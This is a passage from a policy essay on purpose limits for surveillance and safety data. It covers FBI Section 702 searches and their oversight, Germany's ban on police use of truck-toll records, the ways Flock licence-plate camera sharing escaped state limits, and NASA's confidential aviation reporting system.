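The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has eleven federal judges, reviews the rules every year and can restrict or end the collection if it is dissatisfied with the government's compliance. The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) audits FBI searches and must report every breach it finds to the court. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, published long studies of the programme in 2014 and 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes yearly counts of searches. The law expires every few years unless Congress renews it.

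These checks are less independent than they look. The court learns of breaches mainly from the NSD, which relies heavily on the FBI's records of its searches. Until 2019 the FBI, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), did not require staff to write down why they had searched for an American, so an auditor could see the search but often had little basis for judging it.

### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

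For several years the NSD found no significant problems. From about 2016 it found more and more improper searches, many by staff who misunderstood the standard. Some had searched the data for people's names to find anything damaging, without facts pointing to foreign intelligence. A tool for "batch jobs" made this much worse by letting staff run many names under a single justification. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

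The FBI responded by asking staff for a written justification, which they could choose from a drop-down menu. The breaches continued. In 2020 and 2021 staff searched without sufficient grounds for:

- people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020
- people suspected of involvement in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
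- members of Congress

The Capitol searches alone numbered more than 20,000, according to the online encyclopaedia entry *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Senior FBI officials blamed confusion among the workforce. That explains much of the problem, because the software included Section 702 messages in every search unless the user opted out. People who only meant to search ordinary FBI files often searched intercepted messages without knowing it. In the earlier inequality, C was effectively below zero, because keeping to the limit took more effort than breaking it. The batch tool also let one person check thousands of names as easily as a single name.

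To protect people under criminal investigation, Congress required the FBI from 2018 to get the court's permission before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 the FBI had never asked, though the Justice Department had reported several violations. The department also reported that in a three-month period the FBI had run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity".

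The court's heaviest penalty, stopping the collection, was very hard to use because it would have cut off intelligence on foreign terrorists. The court criticised the FBI in 2018, 2020 and 2021 and pressed for improvements, but the programme continued. Individual employees also had little reason to fear punishment. The FBI introduced escalating penalties for careless searches only in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what consequences, if any, its staff had faced.

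### Changing the default

The FBI made its most important change in June and August 2021, when its two main search systems stopped including Section 702 messages by default and users had to choose to include them. From June 2021 a lawyer also had to approve any batch job of 100 or more searches, and from 2023 any batch job at all. In autumn 2021 the FBI replaced a drop-down menu with a text box where staff had to give the facts behind each search for an American. From March 2022 the FBI's deputy director had to approve searches for public officials, candidates, political organisations and journalists, and a lawyer had to approve those for religious organisations.

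The system used to run the search first, then ask for a justification in a text box before displaying the messages. The NSD found several cases in which staff had bypassed the box and reached the messages without giving a justification. Since September 2023, staff have had to fill in the box before the search runs.

| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
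| 2020 | 852,894 | Section 702 messages still included by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Very large batch jobs in one investigation; default reversed in summer |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of the new default; approval for sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for careless searches; approval for all batch jobs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, approval for almost every search for an American |
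| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year of that rule |

These official figures count each distinct search term once, however often staff used it. An older method that also counted repeat searches gave 3.4 million for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022. The fall between those two years was similar under both methods, at 94 percent on the old count and 96 percent on the new one.

Neither method gives the number of Americans affected. One person may account for ten search terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If a batch job contains one American and 49 foreigners, the FBI counts 50 searches for Americans.

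### Better compliance or less searching?

The biggest fall, between 2021 and 2022, is partly due to an investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure, which had inflated the 2021 figure. Measured from 2020, the fall is still 86 percent. The court thought the new default was the only apparent explanation for the drop it saw soon after the change. So many of the searches that disappeared were probably ones that nobody had meant to run, and losing them improved Americans' privacy without hindering investigators much.

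Compliance also improved. Among the searches that the NSD reviewed, the share that failed the query standard fell from 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year after April 2024. That year the NSD reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans, including repeats, and found 68 that failed. Of these, 37 were typing errors and 13 were too broad, mostly because staff left out limits that a lawyer had approved. The other 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. The Justice Department OIG relied on the NSD's judgements and did not recheck individual searches. It also declined to conclude from a single good year that the FBI's problems were over.

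The later fall, from 57,094 to 5,518, looks more like people searching less. Witnesses told the Justice Department's inspector general about a lengthy approval form, two sets of auditors asking about the same searches, and colleagues who feared "FISA jail", as they called the penalties. None of the witnesses who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, and neither the FBI, the NSD nor the inspector general had analysed the causes. But several FBI and NSD officials were very worried that staff were skipping searches they ought to run and might miss a threat. If they are right, the limit is holding partly because it also discourages legitimate searches. The count rose by 34 percent in 2025, which could mean staff are getting used to the rules, but the change is too small and from too low a base to show much.

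The statistics also left out some searches. The FBI's main system had a filter that let users pick a person from a list of those in contact with a target and read that person's messages. This is a search in the ordinary sense, but the system didn't record it as one, so users needed no justification or approval. The NSD, whose lawyers have no access to the system but sometimes watch FBI staff use it, learned of the filter around August 2024. It had the FBI turn the filter off in early 2025 and allowed it back later that year, once the system logged each use.

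An access log covers only the actions that its designers thought of as searches, so nobody can now say how many searches for Americans staff ran through the filter. The NSD thought most would probably have met the query standard, because the filter only narrowed a search that someone had already run. That is plausible, and the inspector general reports no sign that staff switched to the filter to avoid the new rules, although the missing records would have hidden any such switch.

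Labelling is another weak point, because the NSD reviews every search that FBI staff mark as being for an American but only some of the others. In 2021 it found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90 percent of which were for Americans but not marked that way. In the year after April 2024 it found 66 mislabelled searches among roughly 11,000 marked as being for foreigners, and one employee using outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of the 66.

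There is little evidence that the FBI's searches moved to other agencies. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used or approved 7,845 search terms for Americans in 2024, about 4,100 more than the year before. The FBI's count fell by about 51,600 over roughly the same period, so a shift could explain at most 8 percent of the fall. In addition, each agency can search only its own data.

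### A tighter limit on a wider collection

In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for two years, wrote the new default and several other FBI rules into law, and added some rules of its own. A supervisor or lawyer must approve each search for an American unless there is a threat of death or serious injury. The NSD must audit each of these searches within 180 days. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, unless it needs to avert such a threat or meet a legal duty to preserve or disclose evidence in court proceedings.

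Searches under the exception for court proceedings rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI attributes such changes to the varying number and type of prosecutions. One purpose of these searches is to find evidence that helps a defendant, so the rise does not mean that detectives are searching the data for suspects. It still deserves watching, because court proceedings are now the main non-intelligence purpose for which the FBI searches foreign intelligence.

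The same law widened what agencies may collect by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and requiring more kinds of company to hand over messages. In February 2025 the court rejected the government's first application to collect intelligence on drugs, because the CIA's and NSA's rules did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April. Only the CIA and NSA may use the new collection for their own analysis, so it does not add to what the FBI can search. But Congress was able to extend the purpose of the whole programme without breaking a promise, by rewriting a definition.

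Another rule bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee before he became the FBI's deputy director in March 2025, but its personnel division classed his appointment as a career one, so the rule did not apply to him. The Justice Department OIG found no violation, though Bongino declined its request for an interview. His predecessor, Paul Abbate, said he had refused several search requests. The FBI keeps no record of refusals, so an auditor can't tell whether a deputy director examines the requests or simply signs them.

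### Should a judge approve the searches?

The government argues that a search only sorts through messages it already holds lawfully. Such a search can identify the victims of foreign hackers, or show that a traveller merely shares a name with a terrorist. In 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned, and 3,934 for people who were targets or subjects of its investigations. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That is a strong argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it has little bearing on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search them for Americans.

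Critics want Congress to require a warrant for these searches. In *The 702 Ultimatum*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Guariglia (2026) made this a condition of any renewal. One reason for a warrant is that the government would need probable cause to target the cousin in Ohio, but it can read some of the same messages by collecting them from the official's account and then searching for the cousin's name. The FBI's record before 2021 also makes it hard to rely on internal approval alone.

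Much of the disagreement is about searches at the start of an investigation, when an agent may have a tip and a telephone number but nothing close to probable cause. A warrant rule would block many of these searches, which is the government's main objection to the rule and the critics' reason for wanting it. Searches to protect victims are easier to accommodate, because the victim could consent or Congress could write an exception. The harder cases are the searches for people under investigation and the roughly 2,700 terms in the 2025 total that fall into neither of the FBI's categories. Some of those terms were tests, or were searched before the FBI began recording the categories in January 2025.

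The number of searches is a weaker objection to court review than it was when there were millions, which no court could have considered. The 7,413 search terms used in 2025 were still about 27 times the number of probable-cause orders the surveillance court issued that year, but a single order could cover all the terms that concern one person.

Courts have not settled whether the FBI needs a warrant to search the data for Americans. The surveillance court approves the FBI's procedures each year without requiring one. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a terrorism case from Brooklyn, an appeals court held in 2019 that searching the data could raise a separate Fourth Amendment question. In a decision released in January 2025, the trial court ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching for the defendant's messages. It still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted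 in good faith.

### Fewer guardians and a missed deadline

Some of the oversight weakened in 2025. In January President Donald Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with one member and no quorum. Those three had formed the majority that in 2023 recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for access to search results about Americans. The board still published a report in September 2025 on privacy safeguards in US electronic surveillance more generally, which found that the agencies' policies complied with the presidential order under review.

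The FBI's audit office also lost status. Its unit for national-security audits had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would move into another division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month. The Justice Department's National Security Division did most of the work of finding breaches and was still reviewing every marked search. But the 2024 law required those reviews only until 20 April 2026 at the latest, and the department's inspector general urged the division to continue them.

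The expiry date had worked fairly well until then. Congress renewed the law in 2012 without substantive change, but once the breaches were known, it used the 2018 and 2024 renewals to add rules on searching. The FBI also introduced penalties for careless searches six months before the law was due to expire at the end of 2023. An expiry date lets legislators end a power by doing nothing, so a government that wants to keep it has to bargain. In Western Australia, by contrast, Parliament had to pass an act to stop the police using check-in data.

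Bargaining over the renewal of FISA Section 702 failed in 2026. The White House wanted a renewal without changes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). House leaders could not pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal, so Congress extended the law's expiry from 20 to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with wider criminal penalties for abuse, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day Congress settled for a six-week extension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

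Seven Republicans then joined Democrats to block an extension in a Senate procedural vote on 5 June (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension before leaving for recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). That left the law to expire on 12 June.

Missing the deadline did not stop the collection. As McDaniel explains, the law lets agencies continue until the surveillance court's current yearly approval runs out, and companies must keep handing over messages until then. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this in court and stop cooperating while they waited for a ruling, though people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. The deadline therefore put less pressure on the government than its date suggests. The expiry of Section 702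 also ends only the power to collect more messages and does not remove those already in the FBI's systems, whereas the end of COVIDSafe brought the deletion of its central data.

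## Road data: German truck tolls and American licence-plate readers

Detectives want records of where a vehicle has been for the same reason they wanted Western Australia's check-ins. Germany's motorway toll for heavy lorries produces such records, and the statute that bars the police from using them has held through several notorious crimes. In the United States, thousands of police forces search a shared network of licence-plate cameras made by Flock Safety, under limits that individual states and towns have set. Many of these limits failed because an agency that a town had excluded could ask another police force to run the search.

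### Toll data the police may not seize

Toll Collect, which runs the German truck toll system, records the route, time, place and number plate for each toll payment. Officials who check for unpaid tolls may also record a photograph of the truck and the driver's name. Anyone with all of this data could work out much of a driver's working week.

The original toll act allowed the data to be used only for tolling but did not mention seizure. In August 2003, after someone stole a container lorry fitted with a toll device, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll data, reading the act's limit narrowly in light of the code of criminal procedure. The federal data-protection commissioner then asked for a clarification, according to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a report by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche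 Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. In 2004 parliament added a sentence that rules out any "transmission, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions".

That sentence made the toll act override other laws that could have allowed prosecutors to get the data, as section 94ZD later did for COVIDSafe. Without it, a prosecutor could have relied on the code of criminal procedure or on Germany's general data-protection act, which let public bodies pass on personal data to prosecute crimes.

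The first serious pressure on the ban came in late 2005, after a lorry driver killed a car-park attendant with his vehicle and prosecutors could not consult the toll data. Critics argued, reasonably, that the state has a constitutional duty to prosecute crime and was refusing to look at records it already had. The research service thought the ban might be constitutionally doubtful if toll data were the only way to solve a capital crime, but it did not see enough evidence that this was such a case. It still advised parliament to consider adopting the exceptions in general data-protection law. Calls for access to the data returned after the murder of an 18-year-old pupil. *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, by a board member of the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, defended the ban.

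The motorway shootings that ended in 2013 were a harder test of the ban. Over several years a lorry driver had fired at other vehicles from his cab. Toll records were an obvious way to find lorries that had been near more than one shooting, but the ban ruled them out. The federal police instead set up their own number-plate readers along motorways and compared the plates with the times and places of new shots, which led them to the driver. This took extra time and equipment, and the police readers also recorded cars, whose drivers had never been in the toll system. A use limit protects the data it covers, but it can also encourage the police to collect more of their own.

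The ban still appears to stand in 2026. According to Toll Collect's *Data protection*, the company uses the data only for billing, and the law strictly prohibits passing them on. Parliament has made smaller changes, which mostly concern the running of the toll. A 2021 Deutscher Bundestag bill covered using toll data for statistics and as evidence in toll-recovery and administrative-offence cases. A 2025 Deutscher Bundestag bill gave the toll authority and the operator new powers to handle data when checking lorries whose drivers book through a phone app. The federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), published the resulting act on 1 December.

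Some of the German limit's advantages had little to do with its wording. The records cover only heavy vehicles, so G in the earlier inequality is smaller than for a record of every car. Detectives also had other, slower methods. But the statute itself removed the easiest ways around a limit. One rule applies throughout the country, a court order cannot override it, and anyone who wants an exception has to persuade parliament in public.

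### How Flock's shared searches work

Flock had installed more than 120,000 cameras across the United States by August 2026, and about 7,000 law enforcement agencies used them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The cameras scan plates about 20 billion times a month.

Each Flock camera photographs every passing car. Software converts the image into searchable text describing the plate, make, colour and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, and stores it in Flock's central database. An officer who enters a plate sees when and where cameras recorded the car. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) explains that each customer decides who else may search its cameras. It can allow nobody, particular agencies, every force within a certain distance or in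 the same state, or forces nationwide.

Until late 2025, officers had to type a reason before searching. The system logs the reason along with the officer, the force, the time, the plate and the number of cameras searched. Each customer can see two monthly logs, one of its own officers' searches and one of outsiders' searches of its cameras. Neither log shows what a search found.

Illinois law forbids using licence-plate cameras for immigration enforcement. But if an Illinois town shares its cameras nationwide, a search on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that handles deportations, can still include their data.

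1. An ICE officer in another state wants to find a car. ICE has no contract with Flock, so he asks a local police officer, whose own state allows such help.
2. The local officer enters the plate and a reason, and chooses a nationwide search.
3. The system searches the Illinois town's cameras along with thousands of others, because the town's settings admit that officer's force.
4. The local officer tells ICE where and when cameras recorded the car.
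5. The Illinois town's log names the local force and gives the reason the officer typed. It mentions ICE only if the officer did.

The University of Washington researchers call this a "side door". They also found more direct routes in Washington, another state that restricts help with immigration enforcement. At least eight local forces shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol, a federal agency, at some point in 2025. It also apparently had access to the cameras of at least ten forces that had not explicitly agreed to it.

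The side door is the hardest of these routes to close because the limit binds the town that owns the cameras, but the officer who decides to search works elsewhere and may be following every rule that applies there. In the inequality, C is roughly the effort of making a phone call.

### Searches for immigrants and for a woman who had an abortion

Federal agencies' access through local police became widely known in May 2025 through 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Logs from the police department in Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 searches by state and local police, made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Officers gave reasons such as "ICE" and "illegal immigration". Some searches under President Joe Biden also mentioned ICE, but every search with "immigration" as the stated reason took place after Donald Trump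 returned to office in January 2025. Towns that had agreed to nationwide sharing under one administration were still sharing under the next, when immigration officers wanted the data much more.

The same month, a log entry from the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, drew even more attention. An officer had searched for a woman's car and given the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained, the first search covered a week of data from 17,684 cameras. A second covered a month of data from 83,345 cameras, including some in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal.

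The sheriff said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock repeated that she was a missing person and not a suspect. The EFF's documents contradict much of this account. The abortion had taken place more than two weeks before anyone called the deputies, who opened a "death investigation" of the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. The prosecutors said no. A sergeant who said he had run the searches wrote that he was worried about the woman and her children, but he did so almost a month later, after the press had reported the search. His motives may have been mixed, but the stated reason for the search was an abortion, and no camera owner stopped it.

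### What Illinois found

A 2023 Illinois law required police outside the state to declare in writing that they would not use Illinois plate data to enforce laws on abortion or immigration. But police in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, had set up their system so that other forces could search it without making the declaration, as Adams (2025) reports in *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says*. The state's Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, counted 262 immigration-related searches of Mount Prospect's cameras between mid-January and the end of April. He also found that 46 out-of-state agencies had unlawfully searched Illinois data.

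Giannoulias then ordered a sample audit of 12 local agencies, according to the television station WAND. The audit found that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, search Illinois cameras in a pilot project. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reports that CBP searched the network regularly and that one police department did not know it was sharing data with CBP. So even a town that read its settings carefully could have been wrong about who had access.

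In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted to pilots with two federal agencies, which he said were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. He also admitted that Flock had built no separate permissions for federal users and had made inaccurate public statements. The company paused the pilots but denied breaking the law. A spokesperson told the Illinois Times that the border agency might have been investigating trafficking or something else unrelated to civil immigration enforcement. That is possible but hard to check, because the logs omit results and often contain little about purpose.

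Adams (2025) reports in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* that the Illinois law had no specific penalty for forbidden sharing, though a police force that broke its declaration risked losing access to the data and eligibility for grants. A few weeks later, Giannoulias found that police in Forest Park had also shared data with the same border agency, through a system from Motorola, a competitor of Flock, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

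### Flock's technical changes

Flock has since changed its software several times. Most of the changes make one kind of forbidden search harder but leave a similar one possible.

| Change | What it makes harder | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Federal users placed in a separate category and left out of statewide and nationwide searches (August 2025) | Direct searches by federal agencies that a town has not admitted | Searches by local police on their behalf |
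| Filters for immigration and reproductive-care terms, automatic in states with clear bans (2025) | Searches whose stated reason is forbidden | The same search with a vaguer reason |
| Compulsory choice of offence type (December 2025) | Searches with no usable category | A wrong or very broad category |
| Compulsory case numbers and automatic review (by 1 January 2027) | Searches with no case behind them, and suspicious patterns | A forbidden search attached to a real case |
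| Default storage cut from 30 days to seven (announced August 2026) | Reconstructing weeks of movements | Searches of recent data, or of data an agency chooses to keep longer |

The Texas search shows that requiring a case number might achieve little. Both of the sergeant's searches included the genuine case number of the death investigation. A filter for the word "abortion" would have caught his wording, but he could have written "missing person", which is how the sheriff and Flock later described the search. In states with such filters, an officer can still get the data by hiding a forbidden purpose.

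When Flock introduced the offence menu, it made the typed reason optional unless the officer chooses "Other" or the agency still requires one, as Thomas (2025) explains in *Offense Type Dropdown*. The menu's standard categories are easier to count and filter than typed reasons, but the phrase that exposed the Texas search was in the box that many officers can now leave empty.

Another change announced in August 2026 lets agencies choose which offences outsiders may search for. A town could allow searches in murder cases and block those for immigration enforcement, but this would still depend on outsiders describing the offence honestly.

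Florida police could still run immigration searches after the first round of changes. One Indiana university's log for January 2026 contained 38 immigration-related searches by Florida's wildlife police, each covering more than 5,000 camera networks, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. Florida's governor had enrolled nearly 800 wildlife officers in a programme that gives local police some immigration powers. Police in more than 2,300 departments assist ICE in some way, according to *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026), so a rule that excludes federal users still leaves many other officers who can search on their behalf.

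### Why the logs exposed misuse but did not prevent it

Almost everything outsiders know about these searches comes from access logs. The logs were unusually good evidence because a nationwide search leaves an entry in the log of every customer whose cameras it covers. The second Texas search covered 6,809 networks, so a reporter could learn of it through a public-records request in any of thousands of places, and the Texas sheriff could not have hidden it by refusing to release his own log. This partly solves the edit problem, although Flock still decides what every log contains.

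But a log records a search after the officer has the answer, and it deters misuse only if officers expect someone to read it. Mount Prospect's log showed many searches made for reasons that state law forbade, yet they continued for months. The FBI's auditors reviewed every search marked as for an American, but many towns had nobody with the time or duty to read their logs. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm that has sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, argues from that case that audits achieve little when the reviewers are understaffed. Only about a third of Flock's agencies used its automatic review tool before the company decided to make it compulsory.

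The person who reviews plate-reader searches may also be someone whose own searches need review. In some towns the police chief administers the Flock account, and one chief in Georgia searched for his former girlfriend's plate hundreds of times before prosecutors charged him with stalking. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that The Washington Post found at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of using plate readers to spy on people.

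Langley takes such cases as evidence that the logs work, because the logs helped to catch the officers. Events in Savannah give this view some support. The city's police department fired six employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit function alerted it to misuse, according to Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*. But the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, points out that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the arrests can't show whether the tool catches most of them or very few. Flock also keeps its criteria for suspicious behaviour secret, which makes them harder to evade but also makes the tool harder for outsiders to test.

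Publicity has made the logs less informative. A police intelligence centre near Houston advised officers to "be as vague as permissible" about their reasons, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’ About Why They Use*. Many entries now give only "investigation" as the reason. 404 Media also reports that Flock has sharply reduced the information in the logs.

The police have a legitimate worry about publishing search logs. Several departments released logs without removing sensitive details, and a website made the resulting records of millions of searches available to anyone. Those records included plates that officers had looked up, so anyone could use them to find out whom the police were looking for. This is the recursive oversight problem again, since a log detailed enough to expose a dishonest officer can also expose a suspect or a victim. An independent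 auditor with access to the full log would handle this conflict better than either publishing everything or writing "investigation" as the reason for every search. The auditor would still need the case files to check whether a stated reason was true.

A town can't solve the problem by auditing its own staff more thoroughly. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits and software that flags unusual searches, but DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) objects that these checks don't reach the outside agencies that search its cameras. The website campaigns against Flock, but the objection follows from how the network is built. Bluffton can see what an officer at an outside agency typed but has no authority over that officer or the case.

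### The case for wide sharing

Police want wide sharing because suspects often cross town and state lines before anyone knows which way they went. If a kidnapper leaves Illinois for Indiana, a search of Illinois cameras may show only where he was an hour ago. Police used Flock's network in the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University, and the company says its cameras help officers investigate a million crimes a year. That figure doesn't show how many of those crimes police would have solved anyway, or how many needed cameras in another state. Still, a kidnapping victim could die while police ask each town for permission.

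Flock adds that its customers own the data and should decide how to share it. Some states want their police to help ICE, and it is not obvious why a camera company should stop them. The company told 404 Media that it blocks cooperation with immigration enforcement where the law forbids it and elsewhere leaves the choice to its customers.

This reply is stronger for a town's own searches than for searches by other agencies. When Florida police search cameras in a town that doesn't want to help ICE, one community's choice overrides another's, and the software determines which prevails. Langley told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Flock had left its safeguards optional because he hoped local lawmakers would require them, but they had not. For years the company relied on its customers to set limits, though some of them did not know who was searching their cameras.

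Critics such as the Institute for Justice want judges to approve searches. A warrant requirement would add a check by someone outside the police, and an exception for emergencies could cover the kidnapping. But the requirement would not by itself protect the woman in Texas if a judge considered a "death investigation" a good enough reason. To protect her, Illinois would need some way to apply its own law before its data left the state.

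### Cancelled contracts and new laws

Some towns decided to stop sharing data or give up the cameras. Mount Prospect left the nationwide search, according to a letter to Flock from members of Congress Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025). Evanston, Illinois, switched off its cameras and began cancelling its contract, which Flock contested. By mid-August 2026, more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or deactivated cameras since the start of the year, according to a campaign group's tracker cited by Rankin and Lauer. That is few beside Flock's 7,000 agencies, but the company seems to have noticed. It announced its largest set of compulsory safeguards that month, about a week after the Washington Post's investigation. Unlike TraceTogether's users, a town can leave without giving up much that its residents need every day, so L is larger for Flock than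 it was for Singapore's government.

Drivers have no such choice, and the law often does little to help them. In San Jose, California, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she had been. The department fired him, but prosecutors did not charge him, partly because California's laws on unauthorised searches don't cover plate data, according to *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026).

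New rules differ mainly in how much they rely on officers' honesty. At the end of September 2026, Missouri's governor ordered police to state a "legitimate purpose" for each search, audit searches monthly and delete records within 30 days unless they are needed for an active investigation. Republicans in Congress filed at least two bills in July to restrict plate readers. According to the campaign site fuckflock.pages.dev, Washington's Driver Privacy Act bans searches for immigration or reproductive-care enforcement and limits storage to 21 days.

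Lartey also describes a much stricter bill, considered by Wyoming legislators, that would require plate records to be deleted within three minutes unless the plate is relevant to an active investigation or linked to a violation of the law. Police in another state could then learn almost nothing about an ordinary driver's past journeys, whatever reason they gave for the search. Wyoming's own detectives would lose the same history, so they could not use it to check where a murderer had driven if nobody suspected that person until the next morning.

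## Flight recorders and confidential reports in aviation

A pilot who makes a mistake that nobody notices can keep quiet about it. Airlines and regulators want to hear about such mistakes because the next crew to make them may crash. In the United States, they have therefore promised pilots limits on how they use written reports and data from the recorders that run beside the autopilot. These limits have mostly lasted for decades, but the clearest failures came in reporting schemes that airlines ran for their own staff.

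| Record | Who holds it | Who can link it to a person | Main limit on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to NASA | NASA, the US space agency | NASA staff, for a few days | The regulator may not use it to punish anyone, except over crimes and accidents |
| Report to an airline's own scheme | Airline | Review committee of airline, union and regulator | Agreement between those three |
| Routine flight data | Airline | Union gatekeeper | Regulation for the regulator, usually a union agreement for the airline |
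| Cockpit voice recording | Accident investigators, after a crash | Anyone who knows the voices | Courts may release it only where a fair trial requires it |

### From the regulator to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. They told their company, which warned its own pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the company had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

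The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the flying rules and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, started a national reporting scheme in spring 1975. The scheme promised leniency to people who reported promptly, but most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that they remembered an earlier study of near collisions, whose contributors believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data.

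The FAA had also withdrawn a similar promise before. From 1968 to 1971 it ran a reporting scheme for near misses that included immunity from punishment. It revoked the immunity after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. This account comes from the head of a business-aviation association who was defending immunity before Congress, so he had a reason to stress it, but it is still the most direct evidence that people report far less when they lose their protection.

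The FAA asked NASA to take over. NASA already employed researchers who studied human error in flying, and it had no power to punish pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The number of reports rose roughly tenfold.

NASA acts as a neutral keeper of the reports, with no use for them against the people in them. It also wanted the reports for its own research, so it had a reason to keep pilots' trust. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the rules helped build that trust by naming NASA as the recipient instead of just some third party outside the FAA. NASA is not completely neutral, since the FAA pays for the system.

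### How a report travels

Suppose a first officer mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high. No other aircraft is near, and she decides to report the mistake. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describe the current procedure, which is roughly as follows.

1. She sends NASA a form with her account of the event. A separate strip on the form carries her name and contact details.
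2. A reviewer checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it with her name attached, to the Justice Department for a crime or to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for an accident, and in both cases to the FAA.
3. Otherwise an analyst with experience of flying or air traffic control reads the report, and may telephone her to ask why the mistake happened.
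4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her and keeps no copy.
5. The analyst deletes anything else that could identify her, her colleagues or her airline.
6. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The first officer is protected mainly because NASA returns the strip. After that, she holds the only proof that she wrote the report, and a court order could get only an anonymous story from NASA. This makes C very large in the earlier inequality, as happened with Germany's tracing app. But NASA knows who she is for a few days before it returns the strip, so she still has to trust its staff for that long.

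A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, in any enforcement action. This doesn't stop the FAA from opening a case if it learns of the error another way, for instance from radar. In that case she can produce the strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
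- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

Reynard, who directed the system, considers the ban on using the reports essential, but thinks a scheme could conceivably succeed without the waiver of penalties.

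The exceptions for crimes and accidents make the promise narrower than it sounds, but probably easier to keep. After a fatal crash, prosecutors, relatives and journalists want to know what the crew did. The agencies excluded accidents from the start, so they made no promise for the cases in which G would be largest. Singapore's minister, by contrast, made a promise without exceptions and had to correct himself within months.

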